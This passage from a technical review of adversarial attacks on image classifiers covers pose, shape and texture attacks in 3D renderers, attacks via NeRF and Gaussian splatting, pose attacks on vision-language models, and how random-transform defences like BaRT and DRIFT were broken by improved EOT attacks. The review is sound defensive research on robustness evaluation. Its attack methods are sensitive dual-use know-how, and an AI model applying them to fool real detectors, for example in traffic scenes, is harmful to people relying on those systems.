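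With the camera and lighting fixed, these targeted attacks succeeded 98.6% to 100% of the time. The largest movements were on sharply curved parts close to the camera, where a small shift changes the shading most. People who saw each picture for two seconds and then chose between the true label and the attacker's picked the true one in 99.3% of trials.

The success rate fell when the camera moved. Xiao and colleagues optimised over 5, 10 or 15 views and tested on 20 new ones from the same range of angles. For a range of 15 degrees, the rate rose from 67% with 5 views to 79% with 15, and for a range of 60 degrees it rose from 28% to 48%. The rate was still rising at 15 views, so these figures don't show how well a shape attack could work across a wide range.

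### Turning the object, with and without gradients

Shape and lighting attacks leave the object more or less where it was. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) instead varied only the object's position and rotation, each described by three numbers. They bought 30 detailed 3D models of things found around traffic, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and tested them on Inception v3.

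The classifier was right 83% of the time in ordinary upright views, but only 3% of the time in random poses for the median object. The 3% figure overstates the problem because the random poses included many distant views in which the object is small. But small rotations could also cause errors. Starting from poses the classifier got right, the median smallest rotation that produced a mistake was between 8 and 10 degrees, depending on the axis.

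Alcorn and colleagues then compared three ways to find a pose that produces a chosen wrong label. Random search succeeded in 78% of trials. Gradient descent with finite differences, using an ordinary renderer, succeeded in 92%. Gradient descent through the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, which calculates gradients directly, succeeded in only 32%.

The 32% is not strictly comparable, because the two renderers needed different settings for lighting and distance. The chosen labels were also ones that an earlier random search had found, which favours random search. Even so, the gap is large, and Alcorn and colleagues found the differentiable renderer's gradients surprisingly noisy. Xiao and colleagues had near-perfect success with gradients from the same renderer, probably because small dents barely shift an object's outline, whereas turning a bus sweeps its edges across many pixels and brings new sides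 into view. The renderer has only an approximate derivative at those edges.

Finite differences may have coped better because they compare two complete pictures, so they include the few pixels along the bus's outline that flip when it turns slightly. Alcorn and colleagues described the pose with only nine numbers, including two for each angle, so one gradient took 18 renderings. The method would be impractical for a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixel values.

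Classifiers therefore get little protection here from the fact that renderers are hard to differentiate. The protection is weakest for pose, where an attacker has so few numbers to search that gradients are hardly necessary. The search can get stuck in poor local optima because the probability of the target label rises and falls irregularly as the object turns, but starting from many random points largely overcomes this.

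Poses that fooled one network also fooled others much more often than pixel perturbations usually do. Of the poses that Inception v3 misclassified with high confidence, AlexNet misclassified 99.9% and ResNet-50 99.4%, and the YOLOv3 detector failed on 75.5%. This is probably due more to the training photographs than to the attack, because few people photograph an upside-down bus and all three networks were trained on similar collections. Training AlexNet on random poses of the 30 objects cut its error on those objects from 99.7% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%.

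### Building the attack in one renderer and using it in another

An attacker usually can't compute gradients through a camera, a game engine or a commercial simulator. The obvious alternative is to build the object in a substitute renderer that provides gradients and hope it still works in the target system.

Xiao and colleagues tested this by moving their adversarial meshes to Mitsuba, a slower renderer that models light much more realistically. With the same camera and lighting, the classifiers mislabelled about 60% of the meshes, but rarely gave them the label the attacker had chosen. Some of these errors may come from the change of renderer alone, because Xiao and colleagues had selected settings in which the classifiers recognised every unaltered mesh in the original renderer.

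They did better by first estimating the camera position and lighting used in a Mitsuba picture. They matched the object's outline to estimate the camera position, then its brightness to estimate the lighting. They optimised the mesh while randomly varying both estimates, which is the same idea as EOT. In Mitsuba, a reshaped aeroplane then received the chosen label, "hammerhead". In another scene, a reshaped rabbit made a detector miss a chair. These single demonstrations show that targeted transfer is possible, but not how often it works.

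Meloni, Tiezzi and colleagues (2021), in *Messing Up 3D Virtual Environments*, measured how well attacks transfer from one renderer to another, using tools that need no expertise in graphics. They optimised the textures of ten household objects in PyTorch3D, a free differentiable renderer, and loaded the altered objects into a virtual environment built on the Unity game engine. Unity models how rough or metallic a surface is, while their PyTorch3D setup handled only its colour under simple lighting. They viewed each object from 60 positions and measured how much of the classifier's original accuracy the attack removed.

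With a limit of 0.05 on each change, the attack removed 97% of MobileNetV2's accuracy and 89% of Inception v3's in PyTorch3D. In Unity it removed 59% and 31%. Raising the limit tenfold increased the Unity figures only to 64% and 38%, which suggests that the mismatch between the renderers was a bigger obstacle than the limit. Results varied widely between objects. In Unity, accuracy fell to zero on one object and rose slightly on another.

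The lighting in these tests was fixed, so the textures were not optimised to tolerate the kinds of difference Unity introduced. An attacker could optimise over a range of lighting and colours, as the turtle's makers did for their printer, though this would make the texture more visible. Alternatively, an attacker could match the camera and lighting between the two programs, as the Tex3D attack did in 2026.

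### How much the scene costs the attacker

These results support a reasonable case that 3D makes attacks harder. Most scene properties give the attacker less freedom than pixels do, and the changes have to be larger. Shapes that fool a classifier from one side usually fail from others, and attacks lose much of their effect with a substitute renderer. Xiao and colleagues tested their meshes in renderers, and a 3D printer might not reproduce dents that people barely notice.

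But an attacker who has to go through a camera never had access to the pixels, so the comparison with pixel attacks is the wrong one. That attacker needs only some change to the scene that works, and in these experiments there usually was one. Attackers who could change thousands of numbers succeeded almost every time with the view fixed, and those who could change only six could search for a pose without any gradient. The weakest results came from Blender, where the attacker could change only a handful of numbers and had to fool the classifier while leaving the picture almost unchanged. Keeping the picture almost unchanged matters little to someone who can park a vehicle at an odd angle.

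The remaining difficulty is making one object fool the classifier from many directions and in a world that the attacker's program only approximates. An attacker can reduce it by using more views and a better model of the scene.

### Scenes rebuilt from photographs

Since 2020, better 3D models have become much easier to make. A neural radiance field is a network that learns from photographs what colour and density a scene has at every point in space. To draw a pixel, the program adds up colour along a line from the camera. It doesn't have to choose which triangle the pixel shows, and density can fade gradually at the edge of an object, so the derivatives are more reliable.

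Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, encoded real objects this way and searched for a distribution of viewpoints that mislead a classifier rather than a single viewpoint, which makes sense because nobody can place a real camera exactly. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, 2023) criticises the search as slow and its single bell-shaped distribution for missing other clusters of bad viewpoints. It replaces the search and trains classifiers on the viewpoints the new one finds. According to *Omniview-Tuning* (2024), which extends this work to models that combine images and text, the training also helped with objects the classifier had not seen. Alcorn and colleagues had found little such benefit with their 30 objects.

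Gaussian splatting is a newer and faster alternative. It represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs, each with its own position, size and orientation. Each blob fades out gradually, so moving it changes the nearby pixels smoothly and the program can provide gradients. The program can also draw the scene in real time.

*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scene to design camouflage for real objects. Lou, Jia and colleagues argue that earlier methods depended on meshes and simulators that are slow to obtain and never quite match the real world. Rebuilding the scene from photographs of the target reduces that mismatch, which was the main obstacle for Meloni and colleagues. A follow-up, *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), uses a form of splatting in which the lighting can also change.

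Other attackers tamper with the splatted scene itself, which is a different threat because it produces a corrupted file, not an object in the street. Hull, Yang and colleagues, in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025), apply PGD directly to the blobs and fool the Faster R-CNN detector. Because a blob's colour can depend on the viewing direction, they also make adversarial content appear only from certain angles. *ComplicitSplat* (2025) uses the same property to fool detectors without any access to them. An inspector who looks from the wrong side would see nothing unusual, and a painted object cannot change its appearance with angle so freely. *DefenseSplat* (2026) calls these attacks largely underexplored.

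### Models that combine images and text

Alcorn's classifiers had learned from about a million photographs. Later vision-language models, which relate pictures to text, were trained on far more, possibly including enough unusual poses, such as upside-down buses, for the models to recognize them. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, tested this with an attack that needs only one photograph. It cuts out the main object, rebuilds it in 3D with a generative model, turns, moves or resizes it, and pastes it back with matching shadows. Six numbers again describe the change. Gradients through so many generative steps would be unreliable, so the attack doesn't use them. Instead, it needs only fifteen rounds of drawing a batch of poses, keeping those that confuse the model most while still looking natural, and drawing the next batch near them.

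OpenCLIP, an open model that matches images with descriptions, labelled 98.0% of the original photographs correctly. Random poses reduced this to 62.6%, and the pose at the centre of the distribution that the search found reduced it to 18.0%. Ruan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on poses they had found by searching with a different, open model. These poses reduced its accuracy on questions about the pictures from 75.4% to 50.3%, while random poses reduced it to 56.3%. Most of GPT-4o's loss therefore came from unusual poses in general, or from flaws that the rebuilding step introduced, and the search added only six percentage points.

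To rule out such flaws, Ruan and colleagues filmed 12 real objects in the poses the attack had found. OpenCLIP recognised the objects every time in their normal positions, never in the generated pictures, and in 51.3% of the video frames. About half of the effect therefore remained with real objects, which people could match to the poses only roughly.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it, so its scores are a poor guide to how models in late 2026 would do. The method isn't specific to GPT-4o, though. It needs only a few hundred pictures and a model similar to the target to search against, with no gradient from the target or the renderer.

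## 2019 to 2026: defences built from many random transforms

In 2018 EOT broke random resizing and padding by averaging gradients over random draws. One possible response was to make the randomness so varied that averaging over it would help the attacker very little. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) tried this with BaRT, which puts every image through a long series of randomly chosen transforms. Raff and colleagues deliberately used transforms that an attacker can defeat individually. They hoped that a perturbation that survived one series would fail under most of the others.

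### A new series for every image

BaRT has 25 transforms in ten groups. Several are old defences, such as JPEG compression, colour rounding and cropping. Others add noise, swirl part of the picture around a random point, remove some of the picture's frequencies or mix its colour channels into grey. For each image, the system picks up to ten groups, takes one transform from each, and applies them in a random order and at random strengths. The designers set the range of strengths by eye on ten training images, so that they could still tell what each picture showed. They also fine-tuned the classifier on transformed images.

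If BaRT uses all ten groups of transforms, it can apply them in 3,628,800 orders. It can also pick one transform from each group in 672 ways, which gives about 2.4 billion possible series, not counting differences in strength. Random resizing had shown that a large count doesn't protect a classifier by itself. But BaRT had a better case than random resizing, because a swirl and a colour change differ much more than two placements of the same picture do.

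Raff and colleagues tested BaRT against an attacker who knew about it. At each PGD step, they averaged the gradient over up to 40 random series of transforms, as in EOT. Some transforms have no useful derivative, so they used BPDA, replacing the usual identity function with a small neural network trained to imitate each transform. This attack defeated every transform used on its own. NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, a post from the project's side, gives the combined defence's results on ImageNet for the network's top prediction (top-1) and its top five (top-5).

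| Network | Top-1, no attack | Top-1, attacked | Top-5, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 5 transforms | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, BaRT with 10 transforms | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The paper's claimed 24-fold improvement compares BaRT's 36% top-1 accuracy under attack with 1.5% for an adversarially trained network. The ratio is so large mostly because that network had learned to resist only the one-step fast gradient sign method, so PGD broke it almost completely. On top-5 accuracy, BaRT's advantage is about tenfold. Still, 36% under an adaptive attack was a remarkable result for a defence built from transforms that had each been broken individually, and targeted attacks against ten transforms never succeeded.

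### Two readings of a failed attack

Raff and colleagues checked for obfuscated gradients by confirming that the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. They also increased the attack from 40 steps to 520 against five transforms, but this only reduced top-1 accuracy from 19.4% to 18.3%. Finally, they measured how closely the gradients at consecutive steps matched, using the cosine of the angle between them. The average was 0.28 without transforms and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that the attack was moving almost at random because no single perturbation could work against so many different series of transforms.

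The same numbers could also mean that suitable perturbations existed but the attack could not find them. A cosine of 0.016 is small, but two random directions in an image with 150,528 values would typically give about 0.002. So the gradients may have shared a weak common direction under a lot of noise. More steps would help an attacker follow that direction only if the gradients were right on average. If the imitation networks had the wrong slopes, all 520 steps would repeat the same error.

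A black-box attack would have been a useful check because it doesn't depend on the stand-ins, but *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that the original evaluation did not include one. NVIDIA puts the total computing time for the tests at almost a year on a DGX, a server with several graphics processors, and counts the amount of computation an attacker needs in the defence's favour. But evaluators have to run these attacks too, so a high accuracy figure may just mean that they ran out of computing time.

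### Learned stand-ins that were worse than none

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) rebuilt BaRT to find out which explanation was right. Raff's group could not release its code or trained networks but helped with the details. The rebuilt version applied ten transforms from a pool of 26, and Sitawarin and colleagues trained it on Imagenette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. They attacked it with 40 steps of PGD and EOT and a budget of 16 brightness levels, varying only how they computed gradients through the transforms.

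| Gradient through the transforms | All 26 transforms | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Learned stand-in for most transforms | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transform | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever available | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The learned stand-ins, which took the most effort, gave the weakest attack. Treating the transforms as if they did nothing worked better, and using their real derivatives worked better still. Most of BaRT's transforms are differentiable, so the attacker did not need stand-ins for them. The non-differentiable transforms also seem to have added almost no protection, since accuracy was about the same without them (bottom row).

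Sitawarin and colleagues offer several reasons for the failure, including the imitation network's short reach. In each of its first five layers, an output value depends on inputs up to two pixels away, and in the final layer on inputs up to one pixel away, so information can travel at most 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 pixels. Trimming 50 pixels from the left edge of a 224-pixel-wide image and enlarging the rest moves some pixels much further than that, so no amount of training would let the network reproduce that crop.

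The stand-in networks also learned from unaltered images, but during an attack most of them receive images that other transforms have already changed. Their errors also compound when ten are used in a row. As a rough illustration, if each one preserved 80% of the useful signal in the gradient, about 11% would remain after ten.

Although all the imitation networks had reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, an error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical miss of about 25 brightness levels, more than the attacker's budget. The networks were also trained to match the transform's output, but an attacker needs its slope. A more elaborate stand-in therefore isn't necessarily better in BPDA, and trying the identity as well takes very little extra work.

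### Reducing the noise in the gradient

Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own defence of this kind to see how strong it could be. They chose from 33 types of transform, used an automatic search to tune the transforms' strengths and probabilities for robustness, and averaged the network's predictions over 20 transformed copies of each image. They also replaced steps such as rounding with smooth versions to make every gradient exact, so any remaining difficulty for the attacker would come from randomness.

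Ordinary EOT reduced this defence's accuracy on Imagenette only from 89.0% to 70.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues explain this through the variance of the gradient, which measures how far the gradient from one random draw tends to fall from the average over all draws:

𝔼ₜ[ ‖∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) − 𝔼ₜ[∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y)]‖² ] ≤ σ²

For smooth problems with a single peak, the error after T steps shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T + σ/√T. When the noise σ is large, the second term dominates, and halving the error takes four times as many steps. Attacking a neural network is a more complicated problem, but the attacks with the least noisy gradients also did best in the experiments.

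They measured the variance of the gradient's signs on a scale where 1 means the signs are as random as coin flips. It was 0.97 for ordinary EOT. If all pixel values behaved alike, the signs from one draw would match the average direction on about 59% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. This severely hampers an attack that relies on those signs.

Ordinary EOT chooses a new selection and order of transforms for each of the ten draws in a step. One simple change was to keep the selection and order the same within a step and vary only the strengths and whether each transform is switched on. This lowered the variance to 0.94. The gradient at each step is then biased because it reflects only one series of transforms, but the bias changes from step to step. This change alone reduced the defence's accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%.

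They also changed the loss. Ordinary EOT computes the cross-entropy loss for each draw and averages the results. The new attack averages the network's logits, the raw scores that it later converts to probabilities, and maximises the gap

max_{j≠y} Fⱼ − F_y, where F = 𝔼ₜ[ f(t(x′)) ]

Here F_y is the average score of the correct label and Fⱼ that of a wrong one. To see why this helps, suppose that the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999 on one draw and 0.10 on another. With two classes, cross-entropy weights the gradient for each draw by one minus that probability, which is 0.001 for the first draw and 0.90 for the second. The attack therefore puts nearly all its effort into a draw that already fails and ignores the one that still resists. The gap between average scores gives both draws equal weight. (The logarithm in the turtle attack had the opposite effect, because that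 attack was targeted.)

The remaining changes came from research on transferring attacks between networks, which is relevant because a random defence resembles an endless collection of networks, and the attacker has to fool ones it has not sampled. Sitawarin and colleagues tried four techniques for improving transfer, and only one helped consistently. It halves the gradient through some of the network's layers, so a larger share comes through the shortcuts around them. They also replaced the plain PGD update with aggregated momentum, which keeps several running averages of past gradients over different lengths of time, so each step can use gradients from random series in many earlier steps.

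The table shows accuracy with their tuned defence. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks for comparing defences, here combined with EOT.

| Attack | Imagenette, 16 levels | CIFAR-10, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| New attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, momentum seems to have mattered most. Aggregated momentum with the old loss reduced accuracy to 23%, while the new loss and the shortcut technique without momentum reduced it only to 51%. Fixing the order alone also reduced it to about 51%, and the new attack used a fixed order too, so the new loss may have contributed less than a direct comparison with ordinary EOT suggests.

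AutoAttack's poor result matters because so many papers rely on it. Most of its attacks stop as soon as the classifier makes a mistake. This saves time when the classifier always gives the same answer, but a random defence may misclassify an image under one set of random transforms and classify it correctly under the next. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted an image as misclassified if the classifier got it wrong at least once during the attack, accuracy under AutoAttack was still 77.3%.

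Some common checks would also not have revealed the problem. In a 200-step test, accuracy was 74.8% when ordinary EOT used 5 draws per step and 76.1% when it used 20, so the extra draws did not strengthen the attack. An evaluator could easily have concluded that the attack had converged and that the defence was about 75% robust. Raff and colleagues had used the right tools, EOT and BPDA, and had varied the number of steps, but an adaptive attack can still fail because the attack itself is weak.

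### What survived on smaller images

The new attack gained much less on CIFAR-10, where it lowered accuracy from 33.8% to 29.9%. Some of the remaining accuracy may reflect real protection, but the random transforms also reduced accuracy on clean images from 95.1% to 81.1%. Mądry's adversarial training was a better defence for a similar loss of clean accuracy, with 81.9% on clean images and 45.3% under attack.

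Sitawarin and colleagues also tried combining the tuned defence with adversarial training, using examples from their own attack. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 41.3%, still below adversarial training alone, and raised it on Imagenette only from 6.3% to 8.7%. They ran 50 attack steps per training example, about five times the usual number, but noise from the random transforms slows their attack, which needs more than a thousand steps to level off. The network therefore trained mostly on weak examples.

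The 6.3% figure is for the tuned defence, not for BaRT with its original non-differentiable transforms. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked a version that kept those transforms, using CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8 levels. Their attack combines EOT with momentum and takes the gradient at the transformed image, which amounts to using the identity as the stand-in. Accuracy under this attack rose with the number of random transforms, from 3.4% with one to 15.0% with five and 43.5% with ten. But the attack took only ten steps, and attacks on random transforms converge slowly, so a longer attack could reduce accuracy far below 43.5%.

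### DRIFT: training the gradients to disagree

More recent defences try to get more out of less randomness. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, argue that BaRT failed because gradients through different transforms still point in similar directions, which they call gradient consensus. For two transforms i and j with gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, they measure it as

Γ = cos²(gᵢ, gⱼ)

DRIFT places four small filters in front of an existing classifier and applies one at random to each image. Training holds Γ low for every pair of filters while keeping the classifier accurate.

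Guesmi and Shafique tested DRIFT on ImageNet with a budget of 4 brightness levels. Under 40 steps of PGD with BPDA and EOT, a ResNet classifier was 60.2% accurate with DRIFT, 6.0% with BaRT and 0% with JPEG compression. DRIFT barely affected accuracy on clean images, which was 84.7%. With BaRT it was only 50.8%, which suggests that Guesmi and Shafique, unlike Raff and colleagues, did not fine-tune the classifier for BaRT's transforms.

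DRIFT's filters are differentiable, so an attacker has no reason to approximate them. With EOT alone, accuracy fell to 53.8%, which is a better estimate of DRIFT's robustness than the 60.2%. The attack also used only five draws per step. When Guesmi and Shafique varied this number for ViT-B/16, a different kind of network, accuracy was 57.6% with 5 draws, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. It was still falling at 20, so the results with five draws substantially overstate DRIFT's robustness.

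An attacker does not need to sample the filters at random. If the system picks its four filters equally often, running each one once per step gives the exact average gradient in four evaluations. Five random draws take one more evaluation and include all four filters only 23% of the time. Since the exact average has no randomness, the attacker can use ordinary PGD.

The remaining defence is the disagreement between the filters, which helps only to a degree. Suppose the four gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other. A small step along their average raises the loss for every filter, by half as much as a step of the same ℓ2 length along that filter's own gradient. To a first approximation, the attacker therefore needs a perturbation twice as large. The filters would block the attack completely only if their gradients cancelled out, but Γ penalises opposite gradients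 as heavily as identical ones. DRIFT's theoretical guarantee covers perturbations made for one filter and tried on the others, but an attacker who knows all four filters would not work that way.

Guesmi and Shafique checked for obfuscated gradients and found that the gradients were normal in size and closely matched measured changes in the loss. Raff and colleagues also found gradients of a reasonable size. Such checks can detect a missing or broken gradient, but they don't show whether an attack has used enough random draws and steps.

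### Noise and smoothing on top of adversarial training

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, use only two kinds of transform. They add random noise to the image and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which smooths an image but keeps its sharp edges. They argue that the two transforms protect against different kinds of adversarial examples. Noise moves the image out of a thin region of adversarial examples but does little if the region is wide. An ideal filter moves the image back towards natural images, which works best when the adversarial examples lie far from natural images.

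On CIFAR-10, with an ordinary network and an EOT attack, the filter alone gave 1.2% robust accuracy, noise alone 12.0%, and the two together 18.9%. The combination gained more than the sum of the separate gains, but it still gave little protection, and accuracy on clean images fell from 74.5% to 67.9%. The more interesting results come from networks that Stalder and colleagues also trained adversarially. In the table, WRN-28-4 is the smaller network, WRN-28-10 is the larger one, and the attack budget is 8 brightness levels.

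| Adversarially trained network | AutoAttack, no transform | AutoAttack, with transform | AutoAttack with EOT, with transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.3% | 67.2% | 62.4% |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 64.4% | 73.1% | 70.9% |

Averaging over the noise removed about half of the apparent gain for the smaller network and a quarter for the larger one. It also reverses the paper's comparison with the best earlier model, which scored 73.7% under AutoAttack. Stalder and colleagues' largest network scored 74.3% on the same test but 73.0% when the attack used EOT, so it beats the earlier model only when the attack doesn't account for the randomness. The claim of efficiency is stronger, because their network is about half the size of the earlier model and took roughly 35% as much computation to train.

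Even the EOT figures come from AutoAttack, which performed badly against Sitawarin's tuned defence. Stalder and colleagues also designed an attack for their own system. This attack computes adversarial examples on filtered images without the noise. The transform still helped against it, but the unusually large advantage they had seen at bigger budgets disappeared. They suggest that the filter had been masking gradients at those budgets, and that the rest of the benefit is real.

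That is more plausible here than it was for BaRT, because adversarial training gives the network some robustness of its own. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the results for this defence and for DRIFT come from their developers' own tests, as BaRT's did in 2019. A natural next test would be to attack Stalder and colleagues' system with the momentum and fixed ordering that worked against random transforms in 2022.

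## 2019 to 2022: limits and guarantees for random transforms

Sitawarin and colleagues broke a rebuilt BaRT three years after the original appeared, but they needed a specially designed attack, and each new random defence takes similar effort to break. Two results from the same years apply whatever attack an evaluator tries. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image protects a classifier against every sufficiently small change. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that a random transform stops protecting a classifier once the classifier learns to ignore it. The two results seem to conflict, because Cohen and colleagues train their classifier to ignore the noise.

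### Defences that fell without EOT

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues broke random cropping and random resizing by averaging the gradient over 30 draws at each of 1,000 steps, or 30,000 gradient computations per image. Gao and colleagues reran both attacks with the original code but only one draw per step. They also tested a simple defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction.

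| Random transform | With EOT: steps × draws | Success | Without EOT: steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping (Guo and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Rotation | 10 × 5 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

The single-draw attack on cropping used steps one-hundredth the size of the original attack's, while the one on resizing kept the original step size. Attacks without averaging also succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time against three other defences whose published attacks had relied on it.

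A single draw per step is enough because the attack uses a new draw each time, so it averages over the transform across steps. Suppose one draw gives the right direction for a pixel 60% of the time, and the attack moves the pixel by half a brightness level per step. After 50 steps, the pixel has moved an average of 5 levels in the right direction, give or take about 3.5. With 200 steps of an eighth of a level, the average is still 5 levels, but the scatter falls to about 1.7. EOT reduces the same scatter by averaging over several draws before each step. Xie and colleagues' own attacks missed this benefit because they reused the same placements at every step, although drawing new ones would have required no extra computation.

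EOT becomes worthwhile when the randomness is stronger. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on an ImageNet classifier that adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With 1,000 gradient computations per image, EOT with 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, while plain PGD with 1,000 steps of one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time. With half as much noise, plain PGD performed well if it ran for enough steps.

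These results make the 2018 defences look weaker than they did when Athalye and colleagues broke them. Random cropping and resizing didn't stop even standard attacks, which a defence that only EOT can break would at least do. Gao and colleagues advise evaluators to tune a standard attack first and add EOT only if it helps.

### What a classifier loses by learning to ignore the transform

A strong random transform makes ordinary images harder to recognise, so defenders usually retrain the network on transformed images. Retraining pushes the network towards invariance, which for a network F means

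F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every draw t

If this held exactly, the defended system would give the same answers as F alone, and every adversarial example for F would also fool the system. Real networks only come close. Gao and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to work out what happens as a network approaches this condition.

Each input in the example is a single number x. The two classes, −1 and +1, are equally common, and x is normally distributed with mean equal to its class and variance 1. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to ε, here 0.5, and the defence adds to x a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1.

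Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Without the defence, the classifier is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%. It stays right under attack only if x is more than 0.5 from the boundary on the correct side, which has probability Φ(0.5) = 69.1%.

The defence moves the centre of class −1 to 0 and the centre of class +1 to 2, and raises the variance of both to 2. The boundary at 0 then runs through the middle of class −1, so the classifier gets only half of that class right and 92.1% of class +1. Retraining moves the boundary to 1, midway between the classes, and accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%. If the system also takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise averages out and it outputs the sign of x again.

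| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the third column, counting only inputs the classifier got right before the attack. By that measure the random shift helps, but retraining removes part of the benefit and voting removes the rest. The last column is the product of the two before it, and by that measure the shift never helps. This is because the noise causes errors on many inputs that the attacker could have flipped anyway, and the third column leaves those inputs out. Gao and colleagues accept that the apparent robustness comes from these errors,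 unlike the robustness from adversarial training.

They also prove a theorem: as the defended classifier becomes more invariant, its robust accuracy strictly falls. They measure invariance as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree. The theorem makes several assumptions, set out in the paper's *Appendix*:

- The input is a single number, with the two classes distributed as in the example.
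- The defence only adds noise, with mean 1 and variance 1.
- Retraining only moves the boundary.
- The majority vote comes after retraining and uses a large number of draws.
- The attacker's budget is 1.

With a budget of 1, the attacker reduces accuracy over all inputs to exactly 50%, with or without the noise and wherever the defended classifier puts its boundary. The theorem's robust accuracy is this figure divided by accuracy without an attack, so it falls only because accuracy without an attack rises. Retraining increases the share of inputs classified correctly under attack when the budget is below 1 and reduces it when the budget is above 1. Above 1, however, the undefended classifier is wrong on more than half of the attacked inputs, and noise helps mainly by making the answers more random. The theorem therefore describes one measure in one simple problem, and evidence against random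 transforms on photographs has to come from experiments.

### The trade-off on real images

Gao and colleagues defended a network trained on Imagenette with up to six of BaRT's transforms, and ran the same 200-step attack before and after retraining the network on transformed images. Retraining raised accuracy on clean images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Stopping the retraining early would not have helped much, because most of the robustness disappeared before the accuracy recovered.

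For CIFAR-10 they used Gaussian noise and a targeted attack, with 100 steps, 20 draws per step and a budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after | Attack success before retraining | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
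| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Before retraining, the attack almost never worked on the networks in the last three rows, but those networks were useless because heavy noise had reduced them to guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten classes. It is hard to make such a network output a chosen label.

The results in the last column are less damaging to random defences than they seem when compared with the previous column. Among the retrained networks, those trained with more noise were harder to attack, and the one trained with the most noise resisted nearly 88% of targeted attacks. Some of this resistance may arise because heavy noise slows the attack down. But some is probably real, since a network that gives the same answer under heavy noise must also resist some small deliberate changes. Cohen and colleagues had worked out how large those changes can be.

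### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label c that maximises P[ f(x + η) = c ]

Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn separately for every pixel value. In other words, g returns the label that f would give most often if it saw endless noisy copies of x. Others had already proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees for it. Cohen and colleagues proved that if f gives the most common label with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, then g returns the same label for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

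R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The other labels together cannot have a probability above 1 − p_A, so a defender who knows only p_A can use that for p_B, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

For example, suppose σ is 0.25 and the network labels at least 99% of noisy copies "turtle". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58. No change with an ℓ2 length below 0.58 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer, however the attacker finds that change.

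The proof relies on the fact that Gaussian noise can hide a small shift. A noisy copy of the altered image x + δ could also have come from x with slightly different noise. When δ is short compared with σ, the two sets of noisy copies overlap so heavily that the network's answers on one limit its answers on the other. In the worst case for the defender, the network's decision boundary is flat and at right angles to δ, so all the wrong answers lie on the side the attacker is moving towards. The share of copies that keep the right label then falls from p_A to

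Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

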